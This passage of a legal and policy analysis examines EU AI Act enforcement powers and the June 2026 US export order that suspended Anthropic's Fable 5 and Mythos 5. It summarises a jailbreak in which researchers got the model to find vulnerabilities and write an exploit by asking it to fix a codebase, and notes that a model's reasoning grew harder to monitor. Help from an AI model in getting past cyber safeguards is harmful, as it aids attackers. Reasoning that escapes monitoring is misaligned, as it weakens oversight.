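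Independent experts can carry out the tests on the Commission's behalf. The Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel directly and usually finds others through an open call. It must consider any contracts an expert has had with the provider or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. This could exclude many experienced people, because many of the firms that test frontier models do so under contract to the developers. The provider can raise concerns about an appointed expert but can't veto the appointment.

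Article 92 attaches no consequence to the result of an evaluation. If the Commission's evaluators find that a model can do something its provider thought it couldn't, their finding becomes evidence, but the provider doesn't have to adopt it and the model's status doesn't change.

### Requests to mitigate, restrict or withdraw

The consequences come from the European Commission's *Article 93*. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a provider to:

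- take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU;
- implement mitigation measures, if the Commission's own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level;
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The first item doesn't mention Article 55, so the Commission can't use that power to request a better assessment from a provider that has assessed its risks badly. It could instead fine the provider for breaking Article 55, or test the model and request mitigation based on the results. In practice, whether the Commission can order safeguards on a dangerous model may therefore depend on its own evaluation.

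The power to restrict or withdraw a model has no such condition. Read literally, it lets the Commission act whenever a withdrawal is necessary and appropriate, even if it has never tested the model. A provider would answer that the Commission can't show that a withdrawal is necessary without first finding a breach or a serious risk. Both readings might lead to similar outcomes, because EU law requires any measure to be proportionate. The Commission would have to explain why a lesser step, such as limiting certain functions to vetted users, wasn't enough.

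The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request, so complying is less optional than the word "request" suggests. A provider could therefore probably challenge a request in the EU's General Court without waiting for a fine. The July regulation sets no procedure for Article 93 requests, so the provider would rely on its general right to be heard.

Before making a request, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to implement mitigation measures, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. This route would probably appeal to both sides, because the provider writes the measures and avoids an official finding against it, while the Commission gets enforceable safeguards without having to prove what the model can do. If the provider later breaks its commitments, the Commission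 can reopen any fine proceedings that it closed.

### An urgent order to keep a model off the market

The July 2026 regulation also contains the closest thing the EU has to an emergency brake. Before opening proceedings for a fine, the European Commission may order interim measures if the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. These measures can include preventing a provider from making a model available on the market.

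The Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act, meaning that a breach looks likely on first examination. It doesn't have to finish an evaluation or decide whether the model has reached a tier. But if the provider had tested its model properly and reached a defensible conclusion, the Commission would struggle to justify an order merely because its officials were more worried than the provider.

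The power may also be vulnerable to legal challenge. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 don't mention interim measures. The Commission adopted the regulation under provisions that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines. A provider could argue that these provisions don't cover keeping a model off the market, and that only the EU's legislators could create such a power. Article 101 also doesn't list disobeying an interim order as a ground for a fine, so the Commission might have to fine the provider for the underlying breach instead. No court is known to have considered these points. It is also unclear whether such powers extend to a model that its developer uses only internally.

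### Fines and judicial review

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a fine can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently:

- infringes the relevant provisions of the Act;
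- fails to answer a request for documents or information, or answers it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly;
- fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- refuses access for an evaluation.

A fine requires intent or negligence, and a provider that used good methods and made a reasonable judgment about its model's capabilities might not have been negligent, even if that judgment later proved wrong. Refusing to restrict the model after a lawful request is much easier to prove than negligence. So a provider that misjudges its model in good faith is probably most at risk of a fine later, if it keeps resisting the Commission's request.

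The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings before imposing a fine. The provider also gets redacted copies of the documents that the findings mention. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the unredacted file, but they can't share it with the company's staff. This could be a problem if the dispute depends on details of an evaluation that only the company's engineers understand. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and its investigative steps restart that period, up to a general limit of ten years.

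The Court of Justice has unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. It has less freedom when reviewing a request to withdraw a model, and would normally give the Commission the same latitude as over a designation. The court may therefore review the size of a provider's fine more fully than whether its model was too dangerous to sell.

### Can the Commission replace a finding on a risk tier?

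Commentators differ on how power is divided between the Commission and providers. Martino Lena stresses that although the Code requires providers to justify the criteria for their tiers, it gives them discretion over what counts as an adequate justification. If that is right, the Commission can check whether a provider followed its process and explained its reasoning, but has little basis for finding the provider's conclusion wrong.

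Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the civil society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, sent an open letter to EU leaders. They urged the Commission to use all its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Their demand makes most sense if the Commission can act on its own view of a model's risks when the provider disagrees.

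Under the text of the law, the Commission can in effect override a provider's decision that a risk is acceptable, but the provider still decides which risk tier its model has reached. Risk tiers exist only in the providers' frameworks, and none of the Commission's powers refers to them. The Commission can find that a provider's tests weren't state of the art, that its safety margin was too small or that its tiers were inappropriate, but these are findings of a breach, and the provider is left to correct its own assessment. The Commission can also request mitigation when it is concerned about a risk, even if the provider doesn't share that concern.

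Assume that the Commission has designated the hypothetical model trained with 6×10^24 operations, that its developer has signed the Code, and that the cyber threshold on which the developer and the outside tester disagree is one of the developer's tiers.

Under the Code, the developer must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to think that its justification for accepting the risk no longer holds. The Future of Life Institute's edition gives examples that fit this case well, including access to additional tools, more computation while the model is running, and evidence that the original assessment was materially inaccurate. A credible result from the tester would probably oblige the developer to repeat the full assessment, though the developer could still reach the same answer.

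The AI Office might then run its own evaluation and agree with the tester. The Commission could fine the developer for negligently using weak tests. Or, without deciding whether the developer was at fault, it could request that the developer restrict the model's cyber functions to vetted users. To make that request, it would need serious concern about a systemic risk. Such a risk has to be specific to high-impact capabilities, so the developer would probably point out that more capable models were already on sale. The Commission could reply that it had already designated the model, but it would still have to explain how this model added to the danger.

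If the Commission succeeded, customers might not notice any difference between its request and a finding that the model had crossed the tier, but the effects inside the company could differ. The request would cover only the measures it listed, while the developer's framework might require other safeguards at that tier, such as stronger protection against theft of the weights. The developer could also keep using its original finding as a reference point when it assessed the next model.

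### Enforcement since August 2026

In practice, the EU can't yet use these powers on some older models, because models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. These include OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the experts who chaired the drafting of the Code gave in July 2025 as examples of the most advanced models in the EU. GPT-6 Astra doesn't get the extra time, because OpenAI released it in September 2026.

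Because later training by the same company counts as part of the same model, a provider might claim that a heavily updated old model keeps its extra time. The Commission could reply that the update is a new model under an old name.

The AI Office reportedly sent its August requests for information to more than 30 companies. The Code's chairs had assumed that the systemic-risk duties would cover only about 5 to 15 providers. Some of the recipients therefore probably have only the basic duties on documentation and copyright, unless the number of providers with systemic-risk duties has grown well beyond that estimate.

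In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to a Rapporteur article that Uuk summarises. If these were formal requests under Article 91, a misleading answer could lead to a fine.

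The question about monitoring could be the more important one. Martino Lena notes that OpenAI reported in its system card that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway, treating its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. To judge whether that was acceptable, the Commission would have to decide how much it trusted the remaining safeguards, because Astra's score on a cyber test would not be enough.

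As of early December 2026, there is no public report that the Commission has used Article 92 to test a model, made a request under Article 93 or fined a provider of a general-purpose model. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and informal dialogues may already have changed what some companies do. But there is still no public example of the Commission handling a direct disagreement about a model's capabilities.

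The AI Office is also considering longer-term outside scrutiny. On 27 November, it invited experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluations". The European Commission's *Call for participants* describes these as assessments in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a company's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The AI Office asked who should judge the evaluators' qualifications, how to resolve disputes about the scope of their work, and when a company might delay or redact their findings.

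Signatories have to use state-of-the-art evaluation methods, so the workshop could matter even though it won't create new duties. If the AI Office comes to regard embedded evaluation as the state of the art, a company that keeps evaluators out may find it harder to show that its own tests were good enough.

Hungary has gone further, proposing to place EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. These teams would presumably answer to the EU, whereas the workshop is about independent evaluators. A permanent presence would probably need a new legal basis or the companies' consent, since Article 92 allows access only for a particular evaluation with a stated purpose.

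According to the open letter, a more basic problem is that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. The letter calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about, for example, training compute and evaluation results. The Commission already has much of the legal power to do this, but checking a cyber evaluation requires people with the skills to run one. In 2025, the Code's chairs backed a call to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and the wider team implementing the Act to 200. They also warned that unless the EU recruited faster and changed its hiring rules, it would lose technical experts to bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which pays them well and has no regulation to enforce.

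## The US export order against Anthropic's models in June 2026

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models for more than two weeks. It used export-control law, which Congress designed to keep sensitive goods and know-how away from foreign adversaries. Unlike the European Commission, the department could act without first placing the models in a legal class or sending the company a draft decision. It never declared that either model had crossed a capability threshold.

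### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they use the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers (smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that appear to involve help with a cyberattack). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners for defensive security work.

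Anthropic considered the underlying model better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. It released Fable 5 to the public because it judged that the safeguards would prevent users from accessing this ability. It had set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a minor bypass would probably still not give access to anything dangerous.

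Before the launch, Anthropic's staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. A person close to the company claimed that the government had approved the release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

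Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told federal officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, about the research, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*.

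Accounts of the next step conflict. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, claimed the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and that Anthropic had refused. But Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a source familiar with Anthropic who said the company got 90 minutes to withdraw the model and no earlier notice of a national security threat. The article also reports several calls in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told senior officials that the bypass was narrow. So the company must have known that officials were worried, though perhaps not that they were about to act.

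The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign staff, access to either model anywhere in the world. Americans could legally keep using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

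### Was the finding narrow?

Anthropic objected the same evening. It had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, and the demonstration it reviewed showed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The company argued that if the government recalled every model with a weakness like this, no developer could release a new model.

Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an openly available Chinese model, could all identify them. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model.

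This is good evidence that the demonstration was harmless, although the tests were Anthropic's own. It is weaker evidence about the jailbreak, because a technique that works on easy flaws might also work on hard ones. The government had reason to worry that the jailbreak could give the public Mythos-level abilities. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed no such abilities, while Sacks described it as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Trying the same technique on harder targets could have shown who was right, but the government published no such test.

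More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts sided with Anthropic in an open letter on 14 June. Many of them already used other models for the same kind of security work.

The order also came during a political fight. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. These facts made the lack of published evidence harder to excuse, though they don't prove that the order was a punishment.

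### Partial clearance and withdrawal

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Its technical staff met officials almost every day, and on 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. The letter removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place, but he reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

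The version with fewer safeguards came back first, while Fable 5 stayed under the full restriction. This sequence makes some sense, because the government could vet a short list of organisations but not the public. On the same day, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the White House's request.

The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then, the company had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities. The change addressed the government's complaint, but it's hard to see how it greatly reduced what attackers could do.

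Anthropic also announced four commitments to the government:

- to give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models, so that they can test both before a broad release;
- to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify officials and share the new safeguards;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
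- to work towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation across the industry.

Anthropic did not describe these promises as conditions for lifting the order. But they probably helped, since Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentioned the company's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* quotes a post in which Lutnick described working with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". No statute required the government to approve a model before its release, but the department had in effect created that requirement for Fable 5 by taking it off the market.

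Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which it proposed using in future disputes. The scale would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same things. The government hasn't agreed to let such a score decide when it intervenes.

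### Licences, letters and deemed exports

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS normally publishes a list of controlled items and applies the same rules to every exporter.

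In an "is informed" letter, BIS privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect immediately, without a published rule or public comments. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that BIS had sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia about exports to China. The letter to Anthropic covered exports, transfers between or within foreign countries, and "deemed exports".

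A deemed export takes place inside the United States. If a company in California releases controlled technology to a Canadian engineer working there, the regulations treat the release as an export to Canada. The rule exempts permanent residents but covers many people on work visas. Rozenshtein points out that it could have shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem. It could also affect customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for internal tools that called the models automatically, since a foreign employee might use one without knowing which model answered.

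The Commerce Department could impose this requirement on its own. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that "is informed" letters don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). If Anthropic had gone through the normal licensing process, those departments could have had a say in restoring access. Instead, Commerce relaxed the requirement by letter on 26 June and withdrew it four days later.

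In his first letter, Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Under section 4819 of title 50 of the US Code, a wilful violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The civil penalty can reach $300,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. If the department had treated access by 1,000 foreign users as 1,000 violations, the civil penalties alone could have reached $300 million. Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users, so it could hardly keep the models running while it argued about the law.

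### The two provisions in the letter

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the letter's legal grounds as section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, which is part of the 2018 Act, and section 744.22(b) of the regulations. Both provisions allow the government to impose a licence requirement by writing to a company, but it is less clear that either allows one this broad.

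Section 4817(b)(1) lets the department set interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security, for example by informing a person that a licence is required. But the technology must first be identified under section 4817(a), through a process that involves several agencies and a period for public comment.

In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members from both parties asked whether the department had followed this process and, if not, what allowed it to skip it. Kessler later testified that no interagency review had taken place and that the department's "is informed" letter didn't need one. That may be true of such letters in general, but it doesn't explain how the models met the requirements of section 4817. The department could point to its 2018 request for public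 comments, which listed AI as a possible emerging technology, but listing a category there is a weak basis for controlling two specific models eight years later.

Section 744.22(b) doesn't require that process. It lets BIS require a licence for an item covered by the regulations if there is an "unacceptable risk" that a military intelligence service in China, Russia or certain other countries will use or obtain it. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give this concern some factual basis, but considers a licence requirement for every foreign person in every country unprecedented.

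The department would probably answer that a Russian agent can open an account in Canada, so a control limited to users in Russia would be easy to evade. The word "diversion" in the regulation suggests that regulators had such indirect routes in mind. But this argument could justify a worldwide ban on almost any powerful online service, so a court might want evidence, which the letter didn't include, that a narrower control wouldn't work.

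### Is using a model through an interface an export?

A customer who uses Fable 5 sends text to Anthropic's servers and gets text back, but never receives a copy of the model. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that the weights stay in the United States while access to the model's capabilities crosses the border. To call this an export, the department has to say what Anthropic is exporting.

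The weights are the most natural candidate because anyone with them and enough computing power can run the model, so sending them abroad looks much like sending a controlled design. But a control on the weights would affect only the foreign employees who can obtain them, and ordinary customers could keep using the model.

The models' answers might also count as technology, which the regulations define as information required to develop, produce or use an item. Instructions for building a controlled cyberattack tool might fit that definition, and Rozenshtein considers this arguable. But most of what Fable 5 writes has nothing to do with controlled tools, and Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves without mentioning particular answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that dangerous answers the model hasn't yet written are only potential disclosures, and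 BIS has accepted that potential access to technology isn't a release of it.

The department's remaining argument is that access itself counts as an export, which conflicts with its own earlier opinions. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the position that remote use of cloud software isn't an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on the BIS website when the letter went out. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Together, the opinions and the bill suggest that the department's reading is new. The bill alone doesn't prove that the department lacked this power, because legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt about an existing power.

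The department's best reply is probably that prolonged access may transfer some of a model's abilities through distillation, in which a foreign laboratory puts huge numbers of questions to the model and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review, however, compares distillation to reverse engineering. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code. By the same reasoning, the chance that a laboratory could imitate a model probably isn't enough to make access to it a deemed export.

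The regulations also exclude published software and technology, which is another problem for the department. Customers received an export only if using Fable 5 releases its technology, and in that case Anthropic had arguably published the technology by offering the model to the general public. The department could reply that the model was never fully public because Anthropic limits who may sign up, for example by barring users in China. That is a reasonable answer for Fable 5, but it would be weaker for a service open to everyone.

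Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought the letter "so badly drafted" that it might not cover chatbot or API access. If so, Anthropic could legally have kept serving customers, but it would have had to risk the penalties to find out.

### What a court could review

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, federal agencies usually have to explain their decisions, and courts can strike down arbitrary ones. Section 4821 of title 50 exempts most decisions under the export-control statute from those rules, so a company can't simply ask a judge to decide whether the department's evidence about a jailbreak was good enough.

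It can still argue that the department went beyond its legal powers. The Supreme Court made this difficult in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), which limited such claims to cases where an agency acts entirely outside its powers and against a specific statutory prohibition. A strained reading of the word "release" might not meet that standard. The strongest argument may be that the department ignored the process in section 4817 for identifying technologies, though the department would then rely on section 744.22.

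A company can also bring constitutional claims. Anthropic could have argued that the order violated the First Amendment by punishing it for its public dispute with the Pentagon, and that it had a right to see the evidence behind the order. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that a company was entitled to see and rebut the unclassified evidence behind an order to sell its wind farms. But Ralls already owned the wind farms, and courts have been reluctant to recognise a similar property right in trade with foreigners.

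Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer based in the US with developers in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June to have the order cancelled. It argued that the order went beyond what the 2018 Act and other statutes allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). The company also claims in its complaint that no export classification covers access to a model in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

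The department withdrew the order a week later, so the government can now argue that a court has nothing left to decide. Legion could reply that a defendant can't normally end a case by stopping conduct it might resume. The Supreme Court applied that principle to the government in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), after officials took a man off the No Fly List. Lutnick's statement that he might readjust the licence requirements would help Legion. As of early December 2026, no court is known to have ruled on whether the order was lawful.

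### An order without stated reasons

Lutnick's letter stated the legal test, an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use, but gave no facts showing that the test was met. Bloomberg, which obtained a copy, found no explanation of why the restrictions were necessary. The letter didn't mention Amazon, a jailbreak or cybersecurity. Anthropic had to work out from conversations with officials what it was supposed to fix.

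The House members asked for the missing information: the technical evaluations, the names of the people who had prepared them, the criteria for lifting the order, and the name of the official who would make that decision. They also asked whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

At the July hearing, Kessler denied that the order had resulted from a phone call. He said it was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the ...". When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models.

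But Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, either CAISI reached this view after the order, or the department acted for reasons other than CAISI's test results. The public can't tell which, because the government published no evaluation to justify the order or its withdrawal. According to MeriTalk, a July report by the Congressional Research Service noted that some analysts had also criticised the withdrawal for lacking transparency.

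The order's lack of reasons also left other developers unable to tell whether they should make their models less capable, strengthen their classifiers or respond faster when officials called. Anthropic had publicly supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statute with a fair process and clear technical standards. Congress has since considered bills that would replace this use of export orders.

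### No minimum size

The hypothetical model, trained with 6×10^24 operations, is too small for the EU's presumption of systemic risk, but its size wouldn't protect it from an "is informed" letter. Neither provision Lutnick cited mentions training computation. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, about 17 times as many as this model used. The Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule, and the letter to Anthropic didn't depend on it.

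Suppose the model's developer is American and sells access to it worldwide, and the outside tester who placed the model above the developer's cyber threshold reports that result to the Commerce Department. The department could send the developer a letter the same week, on the ground that a foreign military intelligence service might use the model. It wouldn't need to decide whether the tester was right, and the developer couldn't get the letter overturned by showing that it had followed its own framework.

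As in the EU, the developer could point out that stronger models were already on sale, but Anthropic made much the same argument and still had to shut its models down. In court, the developer would do better to argue that access through an interface isn't an export.

The letter's reach would depend partly on how the developer released the model. If the developer served only US citizens and permanent residents and could verify their status, there would be no export to license. After the June order, Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that it could collect data on citizenship and nationality, as HSF Kramer noted, so a future order might not force it to cut off Americans as well. If the developer published the weights, the exclusion for published software might put the model beyond BIS's reach, even though nobody could then recall it. If the developer used the model only internally, the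 department could still restrict foreign employees who had access to the weights. Its legal ground is probably strongest there, since those employees can obtain the technology itself.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control in 0Y521, a temporary category on the export-control list. Developers would then know in advance which abilities required a licence. The June letter set no capability threshold. A published control might set a government threshold for the first time, and the dispute between the developer and the tester would then matter legally.

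### The release decision and the finding

Before 12 June, Anthropic had concluded that its safeguards made Fable 5's risks comparable to those of models already on the market, and had decided on that basis to release the model. The Commerce Department overrode that decision with a restriction order but didn't formally reject the company's conclusion about the risks. Its letter contained no finding that Fable 5 had reached a dangerous level and no reference to any threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

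The letter of 26 June was closer to a finding, since Lutnick determined that "appropriate safeguards" were in place. But he was deciding whether certain trusted partners could use Mythos 5. He didn't say what the model could do, or how good its safeguards would have to be before anyone else could use it.

This limited the order's effect on Anthropic's later decisions. Even if Amazon's technique had really unlocked Mythos-level abilities, the letter would not have required the company to change its assessment of Fable 5 or test its next model differently. Anthropic could also have proved the jailbreak was trivial and still needed a licence until the department changed its mind.

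The order may have influenced other developers more than a formal finding would have. A House member asked how the government could make the next company cooperate with its voluntary reviews. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

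## US federal review by agreement and existing federal powers

No US statute makes a federal body responsible for reviewing frontier AI models. Apart from the June export order, the government has mostly relied on invitations, agreements and requests. It could also use some older compulsory powers to get information from a developer or act against a false claim.

### A threshold set by the National Security Agency

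On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to set up a review of "covered frontier models".

Officials must develop classified benchmarks for "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide how capable a model has to be before the order covers it. The order doesn't define these models by training computation, cost or number of users. Its threshold is therefore based on capability, unlike the EU's 10^25 operations, but it applies only to hacking. The ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not by itself bring a model under the order.

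Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides where the threshold lies. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency. The order doesn't clearly specify who applies the threshold to a particular model. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) treats both tasks as the director's job, which seems the sensible reading.

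A developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. Under the text, this review would come before even a limited release, though news reports often describe it as a review before public release. The aim is partly to let defenders, such as operators of critical infrastructure, use the model to find their own weaknesses first.

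The order sets no penalty for a developer that refuses to take part. It also has no appeal procedure for a developer that thinks the NSA has rated its model's capabilities too highly, though there would be little to appeal, because developers of covered models have no duties under the order. Section 3(c) bars using the review to create a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit, and section 5 prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court.

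The NSA can therefore make an official finding about a model's capability that contradicts the developer's, but the finding has no legal force. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers, however, so the Commerce Department could cite an NSA finding as evidence to support an export letter like the one it sent Anthropic.

### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The government invites developers to take tests of offensive cyber capability, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). Fortune reported that the companies at an August White House meeting had agreed to the arrangement.

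The June order classified the benchmarks and the threshold but not the framework itself, which the White House chose not to release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House still had not released it as of 10 September.

Most of what outsiders know comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on people briefed on the August meetings. According to them, the framework:

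- defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either;
- excludes open models, and disclaims any restriction on them after release;
- limits employees' access to a model during the 30-day review, and requires high-security storage and detailed access logs;
- has various officials carry out the review instead of a single office.

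This definition is looser than the order's, which depends on a benchmark. If Axios' sources are right, officials could probably find that almost any leading closed model is covered. The exclusion of open models is harder to explain on security grounds, since nobody can recall a model once its developer publishes the weights.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release. This makes the results more relevant to the released model but leaves less time to fix any problems.

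The hypothetical model trained with 6×10^24 operations could qualify under the order, which sets no minimum size. But its developer has already placed it below the company's own cyber threshold and would have little reason to ask the government to review it. The outside tester could send its contrary result to the NSA, but even if the NSA believed it, the order would give officials no right to examine the model. Axios' sources also expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems.

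CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, was already evaluating frontier models before deployment when the June order was issued. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nevertheless calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with such evaluations.

### CAISI's testing agreements

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements in 2024 and have since renegotiated them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The article describes these five companies as all the major US frontier developers, which leaves out Meta.

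By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Its work covers biological and chemical weapons as well as cybersecurity, so it is broader than the review in the June order. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified facilities.

Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. This makes the results much more informative because these versions rarely refuse requests. Evaluators don't have to guess what a model could have done if it hadn't refused, as OpenAI had to with Astra.

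CAISI may well conclude that a model is more dangerous than its developer thinks, but it can't make the developer change its own finding, add safeguards or delay the release. CAISI's announcement mentions only "voluntary product improvements". Tom's Hardware notes that CAISI has no permanent legal standing, because Congress hasn't passed any of the draft bills that would provide it. A developer that disliked the results could presumably stop cooperating.

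CAISI's conclusions don't bind the rest of the government either. Only the Commerce Department's leadership could lift the export order, whatever CAISI's researchers thought of Fable 5's safeguards. The June order gives the department a consulting role in designing the review but leaves the NSA to set the threshold, even though CAISI has far more public experience of testing commercial models.

### The request to limit GPT-5.6

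The government made its most effective use of a voluntary process in late June 2026, before the framework existed. Gold (2026), in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed, as a step towards a public launch.

The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit the early release of GPT 5.6. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and wanted the relevant agencies to test and approve the model before a wider release, according to Business Standard's *White House asks OpenAI to limit early release of GPT 5.6*, which relays Axios's reporting.

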